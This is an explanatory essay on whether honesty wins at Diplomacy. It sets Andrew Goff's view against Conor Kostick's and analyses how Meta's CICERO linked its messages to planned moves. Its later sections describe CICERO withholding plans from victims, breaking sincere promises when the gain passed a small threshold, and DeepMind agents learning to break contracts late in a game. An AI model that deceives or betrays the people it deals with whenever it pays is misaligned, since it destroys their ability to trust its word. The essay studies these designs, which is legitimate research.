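# Andrew Goff's view that honesty wins at Diplomacy, and how CICERO was designed

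## The game of Diplomacy, Andrew Goff and the CICERO project

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each playing a European power just before the First World War, negotiate, form alliances and fight for control of the continent. Allan B. Calhamer created it in 1954 and published it in 1959. It has no dice, so a player's result depends on tactics and on persuading the other six. Most people who have heard of the game know it for betrayal. Andrew Goff, an Australian who has won its world championship three times, thinks the best players win mainly through trust and that lying usually loses. He also helped Meta build CICERO, an AI system that played Diplomacy against people in 2022 and negotiated with them in English, and he has cited its play as support for his view.

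### How the game works

The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers, the provinces that players fight over. Of the seven powers, Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey start with three units (armies and fleets) each, and Russia starts with four. From then on, players may keep as many units as they hold centers. Twelve centers are neutral at the start and are usually captured in the first few moves. After that, players can gain centers only by taking them from each other.

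Play begins in 1901, and each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. In the online version that CICERO played, each turn starts with private one-to-one messages, in which players propose moves, offer truces, pass on gossip and make promises about later years. Then everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. No promises are binding. In a short guide to the rules, Meta AI tells newcomers that players can misrepresent their plans and double-deal.

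The rule on support forces players to talk. Every unit has the same strength, so one army can't dislodge one defender by itself. A second unit can add its strength to the attack, even if it belongs to another player. Suppose France has an army in Belgium and wants to drive a German army out of Holland. The French army fails alone, but if an English fleet in the North Sea supports it, the attack counts two against one and the German army has to retreat. England has then used its fleet's turn to help France, presumably because France offered something in return. France had to commit its army before it could see whether England had really ordered the support. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the *Science* paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that describes CICERO, notes that players often can't make headway on their own and so need agreements with others.

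### Why a promise has value, and why breaking it can pay

The essay *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* illustrates the problem with France and Germany, who have agreed to attack Britain together and have sent all their troops north, leaving their shared border empty. In the version below, invented numbers show how many supply centers each country gains or loses over the next year.

| | Germany goes north | Germany turns on France |
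|---|---|---|
| **France goes north** | France +1, Germany +1 | France −2, Germany +2 |
| **France turns on Germany** | France +2, Germany −2 | No change: the armies block each other |

Without a promise, both countries keep their armies at home to guard the border, and neither gains anything. With a promise that both believe, each gains one center and therefore an extra unit.

Once Germany's armies have left, France gains one center by keeping its promise and two by breaking it. If Germany has instead secretly decided to attack, France again does better by attacking, since a blocked border is better than losing two centers. So France does better this year by breaking its word, whatever Germany does, and the same is true for Germany. But if both break their word, both end up with less than if they had kept the deal. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

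The table covers only one year, though, and a full game has many. Germany will probably survive the attack with a few units and may spend the rest of the game helping France's enemies out of resentment. Moves are public, so the other five players have seen the attack, and Germany can tell them about the private promise. France may have given up several quiet years on that border for one extra center. DeepMind (2022) simulated Diplomacy with agents that could make contracts and found that the gains from breaking a contract shrank dramatically when other players punished the breach. But punishment takes time and units, so a victim with one army left can't do much of it, and neither can anyone on the last turn.

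### Lies, stabs and withholding

People tend to call all of this "betrayal", and the word hides differences on which the argument about honesty depends.

A **lie** is a message stating a plan or a fact that the sender does not believe when sending it. For example, France lies if it tells Germany it will stay out of Burgundy, the French province next to Munich, after deciding to move in. A **stab** is an attack on an ally or a breach of an agreement, whether or not the player lied first. If France meant its message in the spring, but saw in the fall that Munich was empty and took it, France has stabbed Germany without lying. **Withholding** is saying nothing about a plan, as when France intends to take Munich but spends the whole negotiation discussing the English Channel. Germany will feel cheated afterwards, even though France's messages may contain nothing false.

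A player can also lie without stabbing anyone. France might invent a Russian plot against Berlin to keep German armies in the east, and then never attack Germany or break any agreement with it.

A change of mind is an awkward case. Suppose France sincerely promises to leave Burgundy empty, then changes its mind and keeps quiet. The promise was not a lie, the silence is withholding, and the attack that follows is a stab. If Germany asks again before the orders go in and France repeats the promise, that second message is a lie, even if it uses the same words as the first. Whether a message is a lie depends on what the sender believed when sending it. Nobody else can inspect a human player's beliefs, but the makers of a computer program can at least record what move it was planning when it sent each message. That is a large part of why CICERO is interesting as evidence.

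A player can therefore lie very rarely and still stab. Stabs are routine at the top of the game. In *Interview with Andrew Goff*, a podcast conversation from after Goff's 2018 title, Amby asked him about other players' excellent stabs. Goff also explained why he had wanted to be the first player stabbed in the west when he played England in the deciding game.

### Winning, scoring and formats

A player who controls 18 of the 34 supply centers wins outright, which is called a solo. The winner takes the whole score and everyone else gets zero. Solos are much less common than games without an outright winner, which end when the surviving players agree to a draw or, in many tournaments, when the game reaches a date the organisers fixed beforehand. A scoring system then divides the points, and systems differ from event to event.

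CICERO's games stopped at the end of 1908 if nobody had won by then, and used a sum-of-squares system. A player with *c* centers received

share = *c*² ÷ (sum of the squares of all seven players' center counts).

Say a game ends with five survivors on 10, 9, 7, 5 and 3 centers. The squares add up to 264, so the leader gets 100/264, or about 38% of the score, and the runner-up gets about 31%. If the leader takes one center from the runner-up on the final turn, the split between them becomes roughly 45% and 24%. That is a large reward for one move, and it comes when the victim has no turns left in which to retaliate. Any case for keeping one's word in Diplomacy has the most trouble with the last turn of a game whose end date everybody knows. (An average result, for comparison, is one seventh of the score, or 14.3%.)

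The setting matters too. Players at the World Diplomacy Championship sit in the same building and play several games over a few days, and many have met before. About 106 people registered for the 2026 championship in Athens, which had three ordinary rounds and a fourth that sorted players by rank, according to the episode notes in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of andrew goff*. The best seven played on the board that decided the title. A good final game can outweigh a middling start. In the webDiplomacy forum thread *2018 World Diplomacy Championships* (2018), a user called dancing queen posted a table of scores that put Goff fourth with 135.8 points, behind Doug Moore with 242.4, but Goff became champion and Moore finished second.

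In slow online games, a turn commonly lasts 24 hours and a game can take months. The CICERO team first aimed for that format but could not collect enough games, as it explained in a December 2022 question session on Reddit under the account name MetaAI_Official. It switched to blitz games, which have five-minute negotiation turns and take under two hours. A player who divides five minutes equally among six possible partners has 50 seconds for each. The team said that messages in slow games are much longer and that players there have more time to question a bot about its mistakes.

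CICERO joined a blitz league designed by members of the online Diplomacy community. The league's players ranged from newcomers to people with good tournament results, and they could not see one another's usernames during a game. The website carried a general notice about AI research, but the researchers did not tell players that a particular game included an AI until afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues say they did this because some players in earlier experiments without dialogue had tried to identify the program in order to attack it.

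A tournament player who lies may still be distrusted at next year's championship, whereas hidden usernames in blitz confine most of the damage to a single game. This removes one of the usual reasons for telling the truth, so if honesty still helps in blitz, it has to help within that game. But players with 50 seconds per conversation have little chance to compare stories and catch a liar, or to notice that a partner has been avoiding a subject. Results from one format may therefore not carry over to the other.

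### Goff's record and his role at Meta

Goff won the world championship in 2009 in Columbus, in 2011 in Sydney and in 2018 in Washington. He also came third in 2016 and second in 2019. Cyrille Sevin of France is the only other player with three titles. Around the time of Goff's first title, Diplomacy World, a magazine for the hobby, printed his strategy article "Taking your Game to the Next Level". He is still active in the tournament scene, and in 2026 he presented Melbourne's successful bid to host the 2028 championship.

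Goff is known for courteous play, and says he is courteous even to players he is about to attack. In emailed remarks to Vice for *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, he said that lying about an attack is usually pointless, and that admitting to one makes a later promise of peace easier to believe.

Meta AI (2022) announced CICERO on 22 November 2022 as the first AI to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy. It combined a language model that wrote messages with planning software that chose the moves those messages were about. CICERO had played 40 games in the blitz league between 19 August and 13 October that year and scored well above the human average.

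The *Science* paper lists Goff as an author, with Meta AI as his affiliation. Its contributions statement credits him, Karthik Konath and Markus Zijlstra with "Diplomacy expertise and data annotation". It does not list him among the people who developed the algorithms or wrote the text, and he said on Reddit that he wasn't an AI specialist. Other strong players also worked on the project. Konath became European champion in 2024, and Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, won the world title in 2025.

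Goff helped to build CICERO for a company that paid for all of the research and featured him in its publicity videos. He could look "under the hood", as he put it on Reddit, and see how the system responded to what people wrote, which its opponents could not. His stake in the project's success doesn't make him wrong, but his account of how honest CICERO was needs checking against the messages it sent and the moves it then made. His claims about human champions don't raise the same concern, because he had won all three of his titles before CICERO existed.

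## Goff's case for honest play and Conor Kostick's case for betrayal

Goff thinks a lie usually loses a player more than it gains, especially when it was for something small and immediate. A false promise can win an extra fleet or protect a weak border this year. Then the moves become public, the victim works out what happened, and the liar struggles to build good alliances for the rest of the game. Allies supply information as well as military support. Negotiations are private, so France usually learns what Russia has promised Turkey only if somebody passes it on, and players don't pass much on to someone they distrust. By his own account, Goff came to this view as he matured as a player and started to put relationships first.

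He also tells opponents when he has turned on them, so they will believe him later when he offers peace. A player who says "I won't attack you" in every negotiation, true or not, gives the listener no information. If Goff says it only when he means it, and Germany remembers him admitting to an attack two years ago, Germany has some reason to believe him and move its armies elsewhere.

But a warning also gives the victim time to defend. Goff argued to Vice that victims can't make much use of what an attacker tells them. If he reveals his exact moves, the other player assumes he is lying, then wonders whether he is telling the truth as a trick, then suspects a double bluff, and ends up ignoring the information. This is convincing for details such as which province he will enter. It is less convincing for the fact that he is attacking at all, because Germany can bring an army home to Munich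 without knowing which province he will enter. Goff himself says only that there is no point in lying about an attack "most of the time".

Goff has also argued more strongly that "Don't lie" follows from game theory and that the top 20 players agree. Others in the hobby at least partly agree. One of Goff's colleagues on the CICERO team, writing on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said the best players lie "very infrequently" because lies destroy the trust they have built. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, says most of the world's elite players avoid lying during games because reputations last from one tournament to the next, and even the best tactician can't win if nobody will work with them. She adds that "top level players pick their moments to be ruthless", which sounds more like a judgement about timing than a rule against deceit.

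Edi Birsan, a veteran American player, also thinks outsiders get the game wrong. In his essay *Diplomacy*, he says a study of the great games would turn up very few lies and even fewer stabs. Yet much of the essay is practical advice on how to lie. A player who plans to enter Sweden, for example, might promise to stay out and explain that the move would expose Denmark to an English landing. The reason is true, which makes the lie easier to tell convincingly, and afterwards the player can claim to have decided that the English threat wasn't real. Birsan also counts withholding information as a kind of lie, and calls omission the classic method of diplomats. England might ask France not to build a fleet in Brest and keep quiet about the fleet it is about to build in London.

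Birsan is also sceptical of trust that rests only on a personal bond. He wants allies to place their units so that a betrayal would gain little, and to make sure both know it. On this view, some of the honesty in elite games comes from good defensive positions, where a betrayal wouldn't have worked.

### Kostick's reply

Conor Kostick thinks Goff's account leaves out how the game is won. Kostick, a historian and novelist, was on the Irish team that won the world correspondence championship in 2012, and he wrote a book about negotiation, *The Art of Correspondence in the Game of Diplomacy* (2015). He argues that Diplomacy was designed so that a sole winner must lie or stab, and that a player who never stabs won't complete a win.

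The layout of the map gives his argument a good deal of support. In his strategy guide *Winning Diplomacy*, Ben James (2021) describes a band of provinces without supply centers that runs across the board from Livonia in the northeast to the sea around Tunis in the southwest, with 17 centers on each side. Near this band, defenders can form a stalemate line, a set of positions that no attack can break. A solo takes 18 centers, so a player normally needs all 17 on one side and at least one on the other.

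Suppose England and Germany have been loyal allies since 1901 and have conquered the whole northern side, with nine centers for England and eight for Germany. England could leave Germany alone and try to take nine centers from the south, but the southern players have probably closed the line by then. Germany's centers are nearby and often badly guarded, because Germany trusts England. A strategy article on The Diplomatic Pouch, a website for Diplomacy players, also concludes that a player who shares one side of the line with an ally has to stab that ally to solo.

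Many players take this to be the point of the game. The Diplomatic Pouch's *On Matters of True and Everlasting Diplomacy* treats a draw as an agreement to stop playing, so a drawn game was never finished. A tribute published after Calhamer's death in the Daily Illuminator (2013), Steve Jackson Games' news page, told readers that "you simply will not win unless you lie". In *how to play diplomacy part 4 deceptions* (2018), a blogger has no patience with people who claim to win without betraying anyone. He allows that a player might very occasionally win without breaking an alliance. But even if England never promised to leave France alone, its attack still works because France trusted it.

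Kostick's claim about design is weaker for lies than for stabs. In his account on The Diplomatic Pouch, Calhamer recalled that the freedom to lie "came up almost incidentally". He allowed it because that was realistic and by far the most workable rule. He doesn't seem to have set out to make a game about lying. But Kostick's argument doesn't depend on Calhamer's intent, because the 18-center rule and the shape of the map push players to attack their allies anyway.

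### What Goff and Kostick disagree about

Goff doesn't deny that good players stab, and one of his answers to Kostick is that CICERO does too, though rarely. Kostick says that a winner must lie *or* stab, so the two men agree on more than it first appears. England can stab Germany without lying if it says nothing about its plans, or if it announces that the alliance is over and then attacks. Kostick's argument refutes the view that a player should never turn on an ally. To refute Goff as well, he would have to show that the decisive stab usually fails unless the attacker lies first.

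A player who refuses to lie will sometimes lose a chance to win. If England plans to attack Germany, it needs the German armies to be in the wrong place, and a careful Germany will ask about the English fleet that has just appeared off Denmark. If England dodges the question, Germany may well conclude that an attack is coming. Birsan advises players not to ask whether an ally is about to stab them, partly because most people will lie and partly because the question may give them the idea. Goff therefore has to show that, over time, his reputation for honesty gains him more than he loses by refusing to lie.

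They also seem to mean different things by success. James estimates that about 30% of competitive online games with negotiation end in a solo, or roughly one solo per 25 games for an average player. The most dangerous players may solo in a quarter of their games or a little more. A tournament player can therefore do very well without soloing often, by surviving with a good number of centers and sharing the result with a reliable partner. James complains that online ranking systems reward draws, and that sophisticated players exchange dozens of pages of terms to rule out a stab and then settle for a three-way or four-way draw. If he is right, agreement among the top 20 may partly reflect how their events award points, and they might lie more if a draw earned nothing.

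Brian Cannon holds a position between the two in *"Trust Me" (And Other Tall Tales)*. He agrees with Goff that the game is about trust, but he wants trust partly to set up the stab that wins.

### When a lie pays

Game theory has no general theorem against lying. By the standard argument, honest cooperation fails in a game that ends on a known date. Nobody has a reason to keep a promise on the last turn, so nobody believes one. That leaves no cooperation to protect on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. In a game with no fixed end, honest cooperation can be stable if the players care enough about the future, but it can also be stable for everyone to ignore what the others say. John Nash and Lloyd Shapley, two of the founders of the field, helped to invent a game about broken deals, now known as So Long Sucker. Its rules, quoted in Cabinet's *The Games Game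 Theorists Play*, include the warning that "at some point it may be to the advantage of a player to renege".

What the theory offers is a way to work out when a lie is worth telling. Let *g* be the extra supply centers that a lie brings this year, compared with telling the truth. Let *v* be the number of centers per year that other players' cooperation is worth, *p* the chance that they find out and withdraw it, and *n* the number of years left after this one. Alliances also end for other reasons, so let *d* be the chance that this one would have lasted another year anyway. The lie pays if

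*g* > *p* × *v* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ).

The table uses invented numbers to show the expected loss in centers for three cases. In all three, the game stops at the end of 1908, as CICERO's did, a lie brings one extra center, and *d* is 0.8. In the first two columns of losses, only the victim stops cooperating, and the liar loses half a center a year. In the last column, the victim also convinces other players, and the liar loses one center a year.

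| Year of the lie | Victim certain to find out | Victim has a 50% chance of finding out | Victim certain to find out and convinces others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 1904 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 2.36 |
| 1905 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| 1907 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1908 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lie is worth telling wherever the loss is below 1. If the victim is certain to find out, lying is a mistake until 1905. If the victim also turns other players against the liar, it is a mistake until 1907. If there is only an even chance of discovery, the lie is worth telling in every year of the game. Goff's advice is therefore sound for early lies that the next set of moves will expose, but much weaker for lies that may never be discovered, such as an invented rumour about Russia.

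A solo is the extreme case. A lie that wins the eighteenth center ends the game, so the liar has no more cooperation to lose and the other players can no longer retaliate. Within that one game, Kostick is right to favor betrayal on the final move.

*g* should count only what the lie adds to an attack that France would have made anyway, because Germany will see the attack and probably stop cooperating whether or not France lied. The case for Goff's practice is strongest when Munich is already empty and Germany isn't asking questions, since the lie then adds almost nothing and makes France's next promise harder to believe. But if Germany asks, and would move an army back to Munich unless France lied, the lie may be worth a whole center.

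Trust also affects whether a lie is worthwhile, because a lie gains nothing unless somebody believes it. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* illustrates this with a traveller dying in the desert who offers a driver $100 on reaching town. The driver sees that the traveller will have no reason to pay once they arrive, and drives off alone. A known liar in Diplomacy has the same trouble getting a deal. A player who has been honest for seven years will find it much easier to get an ally's armies out of the way in the eighth, so a player with a good reputation loses more by lying early and gains more by lying late. *How to Lie*, in Diplomacy World, similarly concludes that lying at every opportunity has limited success and that players should learn to lie selectively.

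So far, this covers only trust within a single game. Damage to a player's reputation in future games adds another loss to the right-hand side of the formula, and it is the only loss left on the last turn. For someone like Goff, who meets many of the same people at championships every year, it could be large enough to rule out a lie even in 1908. Nolen gives this reason for elite players' honesty, but it doesn't apply in a blitz game with hidden usernames. Reputation also makes Goff's own titles hard to interpret. He may win because honesty works, or because opponents already know he is honest, and a newcomer who copied him would have to play many games to earn that reputation.

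### Broken agreements between AI agents

In a DeepMind simulation, János Kramár and colleagues tested a version of this trade-off. Their 2022 paper in *Nature Communications*, "Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy", used programs that couldn't chat but could agree on contracts restricting their moves in the coming turn. According to DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, programs that negotiated and kept their contracts clearly beat programs that couldn't communicate.

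The researchers then added programs that broke contracts. One kind accepted a contract and then chose its moves as if the contract didn't exist. A more cunning kind chose the moves that would work best if its partner kept the contract. When nobody punished a breach, both kinds did better than the honest negotiators, and the cunning kind did so overwhelmingly.

The researchers then tested two kinds of defender. The first kind stopped negotiating with any program that had broken a contract with it. The second spent the rest of the game trying to reduce the offender's prospects. Both reduced the advantage of cheating, and the second worked better. Finally, the researchers let a cheating program learn, over many games, when it was worth breaking a contract with defenders of the second kind. It ended up keeping more than 99.7% of its contracts. It broke the few others late in the game, when the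 immediate gain was large and the partner could do little to retaliate, and this gave it a slight advantage.

That is close to what the formula predicts, and it partly supports both Goff and Kostick. A player can be honest almost all the time for purely selfish reasons and still do best by cheating near the end. But the researchers built the grudge into the programs, whereas a human victim may forgive, or may have a more urgent enemy. The contracts also covered only one turn, and the partner could see every breach. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about rumours, vague promises or silence, which take up much of a human negotiation. It supports Goff's reasoning about punishment but isn't evidence of how champions behave.

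### How often human players lie

The best evidence on human behaviour comes from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), a study of 12 online games, some of which lasted about a month. Players sent their messages through a bot, which delivered each one only after the sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. The study collected 17,289 labelled messages.

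Slightly under 5% of the messages were lies. In the nine games for which the paper gives a detailed count, players marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies, or 4.5%. That fits the claim that lying is rare, but it is still about 66 lies per game, or nine per player. Most messages in a game of Diplomacy are greetings, small talk and routine coordination, which nobody has a reason to lie about, so a player could lie at every important moment and still tell the truth 95% of the time.

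The recipients were poor at spotting lies. They scored 22.5 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how many lies they caught with how many of their accusations were right. This is bad for Goff's argument, which depends on lies being exposed, although the recipients gave their verdicts when each message arrived and many will have learned the truth once they saw the moves. In an earlier study, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues examined 249 games, according to Science News' *A few key signs betray betrayal*. The players never expected the betrayal, as Bruce Schneier (2015) relates in *Detecting Betrayal in Diplomacy Games*, but a program that looked for changes in tone and in talk about plans could predict it 57% of the time. Players tended to become more cheerful before they betrayed someone.

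Betrayal helped some players in the Peskov study and hurt others. One Russia broke two promises in a row, found that nobody believed its excuses, and was soon out of the game. In another game, in which the players together marked 8% of their messages as lies, Italy came to control the board. It talked England into betraying Germany, then turned on England. When the others united against it, Italy told each of them privately that it would accept a draw, and attacked while they waited for the game to end. It won the prize for the most successful lies, but it didn't win solo and had to share the winners' bonus. One player claimed to have a "reputation in this hobby for being sincere", marked the message as a lie, and was believed. That is a reason for some caution when strong players describe themselves as honest.

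The study can't settle what the best players do, because its 5% figure covers all participants together, from top-ranked competitors to committed beginners. On average, they had played more than fifty games each. The researchers also paid $10 to whoever told the most successful lies in a game, compared with $24 for winning and at least $40 for finishing, which may have encouraged extra lying. They counted deliberate omissions as deception, so some messages that players marked as lies may have withheld information rather than stated something false. Testing Goff's claim about the top 20 directly would require collecting labels like these from champions and comparing how often they lied in the games they won and the games they lost.

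## How CICERO's messages were tied to its planned moves

CICERO's plans were recorded, unlike those of the players in the Peskov study. Each message started as an **intent**, a set of planned moves for CICERO and the player it was writing to, which a language model then turned into English. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the moves the two players would most likely make, this turn and over the next few, if neither wrote anything more. A "move" here is a full set of orders, one for each of a player's units.

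### From a plan to a message

In one of the researchers' examples, CICERO plays France and has been fighting England. It offers a truce, and England replies that it will leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. CICERO must then decide what to do this turn and what to write back.

The planning module first predicts everyone else's moves, starting from a model that imitates human players based on the board and CICERO's conversations. False messages can easily mislead such a model. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues tried, it gave a 94% chance that England would land an army in Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to land in Belgium, which England had not done, and the model gave Belgium an 85% chance. People rarely send such thanks without a deal, so the model treated the message as evidence of one.

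An algorithm called piKL corrects for this by assuming that players also care about their results. In simplified form, it predicts that a player will choose move *a* with a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) ÷ λ).

Here τ(*a*) is the probability that a human would play move *a* after that conversation, and *Q*(*a*) is the score the player can expect from it. A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do, while a small λ makes it favor the moves with the highest expected scores. CICERO tries a range of λ values because it can't know what sort of player it is facing. It also runs the calculation separately for each opponent, because Italy, for example, can't react to a conversation between France and England that it hasn't seen.

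After England's reply, CICERO estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat. It planned to withdraw its own fleet, as agreed, and to start moving its armies away from the coast. When the researchers replaced this reply with a hostile one, CICERO predicted an attack and planned to attack Edinburgh. In a third version, England accepted the truce but also wanted the French armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO pulled back the fleet but kept the armies on the coast, because moving them would have left it too exposed.

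The intent also includes a move for England. CICERO considers only moves that England might plausibly make, either because they would benefit England or because the conversation suggests them. It then picks the one best for itself.

The dialogue model receives both planned moves, the board, and CICERO's earlier conversations, and writes candidate messages. Filters then remove the bad ones. Sixteen classifiers that check for nonsense rejected 53% of the candidates in the league games.

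CICERO recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it plays the latest version. In blitz games, the team had to accept that some messages would not reflect the latest plan. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, so a separate machine handled each of the six conversations, and a new message from Germany did not interrupt the machine writing to England. England could therefore receive a message based on a plan that Germany's message had just made outdated.

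### Training the dialogue model to follow the plan

The researchers had 40,408 online games with dialogue, containing almost 13 million messages. To train the dialogue model to write messages based on a plan, they needed to pair each message with the plan behind it, but the players had never recorded their plans.

The moves that players went on to make are an unreliable substitute for the plans behind their messages. If a human France writes "I'll stay out of Burgundy" and then moves in, a model trained on that message paired with that move learns to promise peace when it is planning to attack. The pairing can also mislead when France was sincere but a later message changed its plan.

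So the team trained another model, the intent model, to work out which moves a message implied, using only turns in which the players seemed to have told the truth. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the researchers built a rough lie detector. For each turn, a language model estimated how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. They chose that cut-off themselves, so it isn't an estimate of how often people lied. The detector can pick up a broken promise about a move, but it would probably miss a false rumour.

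The intent model then labelled every message in the dataset with predicted moves. Its input was the conversation up to that message, followed by an invented exchange in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. If France promised to stay out of Burgundy, the label should have shown France staying out, even if the person playing France actually attacked. The dialogue model therefore still trained on human lies, but most of them were labelled with moves that would have made them true.

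On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, the predicted moves matched the content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler baseline. Most of the improvement came from two changes unrelated to lies. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised the figure to 87%, and the invented confirmations raised it to 93%. Removing the suspected lies added the last four points, or about eight messages.

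Two expert players judged unfiltered messages in 126 positions from human games to test how intents affected CICERO's own writing. Both had co-written the paper and had picked the positions because they were interesting, but they didn't know which model had written each message.

| What the model could see | Consistent with CICERO's plan | Consistent with the board | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
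| Conversation only | 76.2% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 83.3% | 84.1% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 92.9% | 87.3% | 37.3% |

Adding intents cut the number of messages that failed the plan test from 21 to 9 out of 126. The model in the top row had no access to the plan and still passed three-quarters of the time, presumably because many Diplomacy messages contain no commitments.

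It is less clear whether intents improved CICERO's results. A team member posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official called intents critical to the research, but said the team had not tested a version without them on human players, who would probably have found it frustrating. In simulated games against six bots that imitated humans, CICERO averaged 32.0% of the score with intents and 35.5% with neither intents nor filters. Bakhtin and colleagues attributed this to the bots being friendlier to anyone who sent them many messages, regardless of content. Against six copies of CICERO, removing intents made almost no difference.

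### What the filters blocked

The dialogue model sometimes contradicted its intent, so the team added a check. A model estimated how likely CICERO's planned move was given the conversation so far, with and without the new message. CICERO dropped the message if it made the move look noticeably less likely. A false promise to leave Munich alone should fail this test, because the promise makes an attack on Munich look less likely.

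The team tuned the check on 1,013 messages from games an early version played against humans. Annotators had marked 20 of these messages as contradicting the plan. The check caught 13 of the 20 (65%), but it also rejected 24% of the other messages. It covered only CICERO's own move for the current turn.

The **value-based filter** dealt with the opposite problem, that a player who describes its plans accurately will warn its victims of attacks. CICERO took eight candidate messages, predicted how the recipient would respond to each, and estimated the score its planned move would then bring. If the best and worst scores differed by more than a set threshold, it discarded the bottom three messages and chose at random from the rest. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. When experts compared kept and discarded messages and had a preference, they chose the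 kept one 62% of the time.

This filter made CICERO withhold information, and the dialogue model had already learned some discretion from human players. In one example in the *Science* paper, CICERO is England and plans to land an army in Norway and send a fleet aggressively into the Barents Sea, on Russia's northern coast. It tells Germany about both moves. When it writes to Russia, it says nothing false, but it asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway and leaves out the fleet. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that some top human players do the same, deceiving on purpose without ever saying anything untrue.

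The value-based filter doesn't test whether a message is true, so it might well have ranked a false reassurance above an honest warning if the reassurance had passed the intent check. True reassurances could score well too. Noam Brown told the podcast No Priors about a player who was nervous about CICERO's units near the border. CICERO was planning to move the other way, and it promised not to attack.

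Goff thinks leaks did little harm. He told Vice that CICERO performed better "even if CICERO just straight out said it was attacking". His colleagues evidently thought some leaks were worth stopping, and the experts' mild preference for the messages the filter kept supports their view. The two views can be reconciled because the filter acted in a minority of cases and removed only the worst candidates. CICERO could still admit to an attack, and Goff says it usually answered direct questions honestly.

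### When CICERO dropped a promise

Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's creators, said that all its messages matched what it was planning at the time, but that "sometimes it changes its mind", a remark quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. How readily it did so depended on the rule for choosing its final move. CICERO played the move with the highest total of

expected score + λ × ln(probability of the move given the conversation),

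with λ set to 0.003. The probability is the imitation model's estimate of how likely a human in CICERO's seat would be to play that move after those messages. A promise usually makes the promised move more likely, so the second term pulls CICERO towards keeping its word.

The pull is weak. Suppose the promised move has a probability of 0.9 and a betrayal has a probability of 0.01. CICERO betrays its partner if the betrayal raises its expected score by more than

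0.003 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.01) = 0.003 × 4.5 ≈ 0.0135.

A solo is worth 1 on this scale, so the betrayal has to gain about 1.35 percentage points of the final score. In the endgame with 10, 9, 7, 5 and 3 centers, taking one center from the runner-up was worth about seven points, more than five times that threshold. Even if a human would betray the partner only once in a thousand such cases, the threshold rises only to about 2 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the effect as a preference for consistency when several moves have similar values. CICERO might also never have considered a very unlikely betrayal, because it kept only the 35 most likely candidate moves for each player.

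CICERO mostly used larger values of λ to predict other people's moves. With λ at 0.03, close to one of the values it tried, the promised move would still be almost sixty times as likely as a betrayal that gained the player 0.0135. CICERO could therefore expect a partner to keep a promise that it would have been ready to break itself.

Sending a promise could also change the plan behind it. Suppose CICERO is playing France and expects Germany to guard Munich. An attack would fail, so CICERO plans to leave Munich alone and truthfully tells Germany so. If it then recalculates and expects Germany to believe the message and send the army elsewhere, Munich becomes worth taking. CICERO switches to attacking once the gain passes the threshold, and so betrays Germany even though its promise was honest when sent.

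Germany might never hear about the change. The model that determined when CICERO wrote, and to whom, took the board and the conversation as input but not CICERO's intents, so a new plan did not necessarily prompt a new message. Even if CICERO did write again, the value-based filter might remove an honest warning.

On Reddit, Goff said that CICERO only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan. *We Need to Talk About Cicero* objects that if messages only have to match CICERO's plans at the moment of sending, blatant betrayals can pass as changes of plan. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, argues that an honest commitment must also be kept. By that standard, even a human player who promises sincerely and later changes their mind is dishonest. This stretches the ordinary meaning of a lie, but an ally deciding whether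 to leave Munich empty needs to know what France will do, and a sincere promise is little help if France changes its plan thirty seconds later.

CICERO's promises about later turns had an even weaker basis. To save time, CICERO planned only the current turn, and a model that imitated humans filled in the rest of the intent. In a sample game that Meta AI published, Italy tells CICERO, playing Austria, in 1901 that it will need help in 1902. CICERO replies, "Of course, happy to do that!" The planning module had not worked out whether helping Italy the next year was a good idea.

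Intents also left out other players' moves and any facts besides moves. If CICERO had told Germany about an invented Russian plot against Berlin, nothing in the intent would have contradicted it, and only the general filters for nonsense might have caught it.

### Goff's reasons for honesty and CICERO's

CICERO's design follows much of Goff's advice. It favored true statements about the current turn and looked for deals that partners had some reason to accept. But Goff wants both sides to gain so that the alliance lasts, while CICERO needed a partner's cooperation only until the orders went in. It chose the partner's move that was best for CICERO, from a list that could include moves the partner merely seemed likely to make after the conversation.

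The larger difference is that CICERO, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the course of a game. Goff, by contrast, keeps his word in 1903 partly because he wants Germany's help in 1906. The model that estimated CICERO's scores used the board and recent orders but not the conversations, so capturing Munich had the same estimated value whether or not CICERO had promised to leave it alone. If Germany sent an angry message afterwards, CICERO could predict that Germany would now be hostile, but it had not considered that hostility when it chose to attack.

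CICERO's threshold for breaking a promise also did not depend on how many years of cooperation were left to lose. With the same two probabilities, it was 0.0135 both in 1902 and on the last turn of 1908.

Adam Lerer, one of the lead researchers, has explained that the team designed CICERO not to lie mainly because it could not account for the long-term consequences of lying. If the planning module had been free to choose false messages, it would have weighed what a lie could gain that turn but not the harm it would do later, so it would probably have lied too often. The researchers therefore built in the kind of restraint that Goff recommends.

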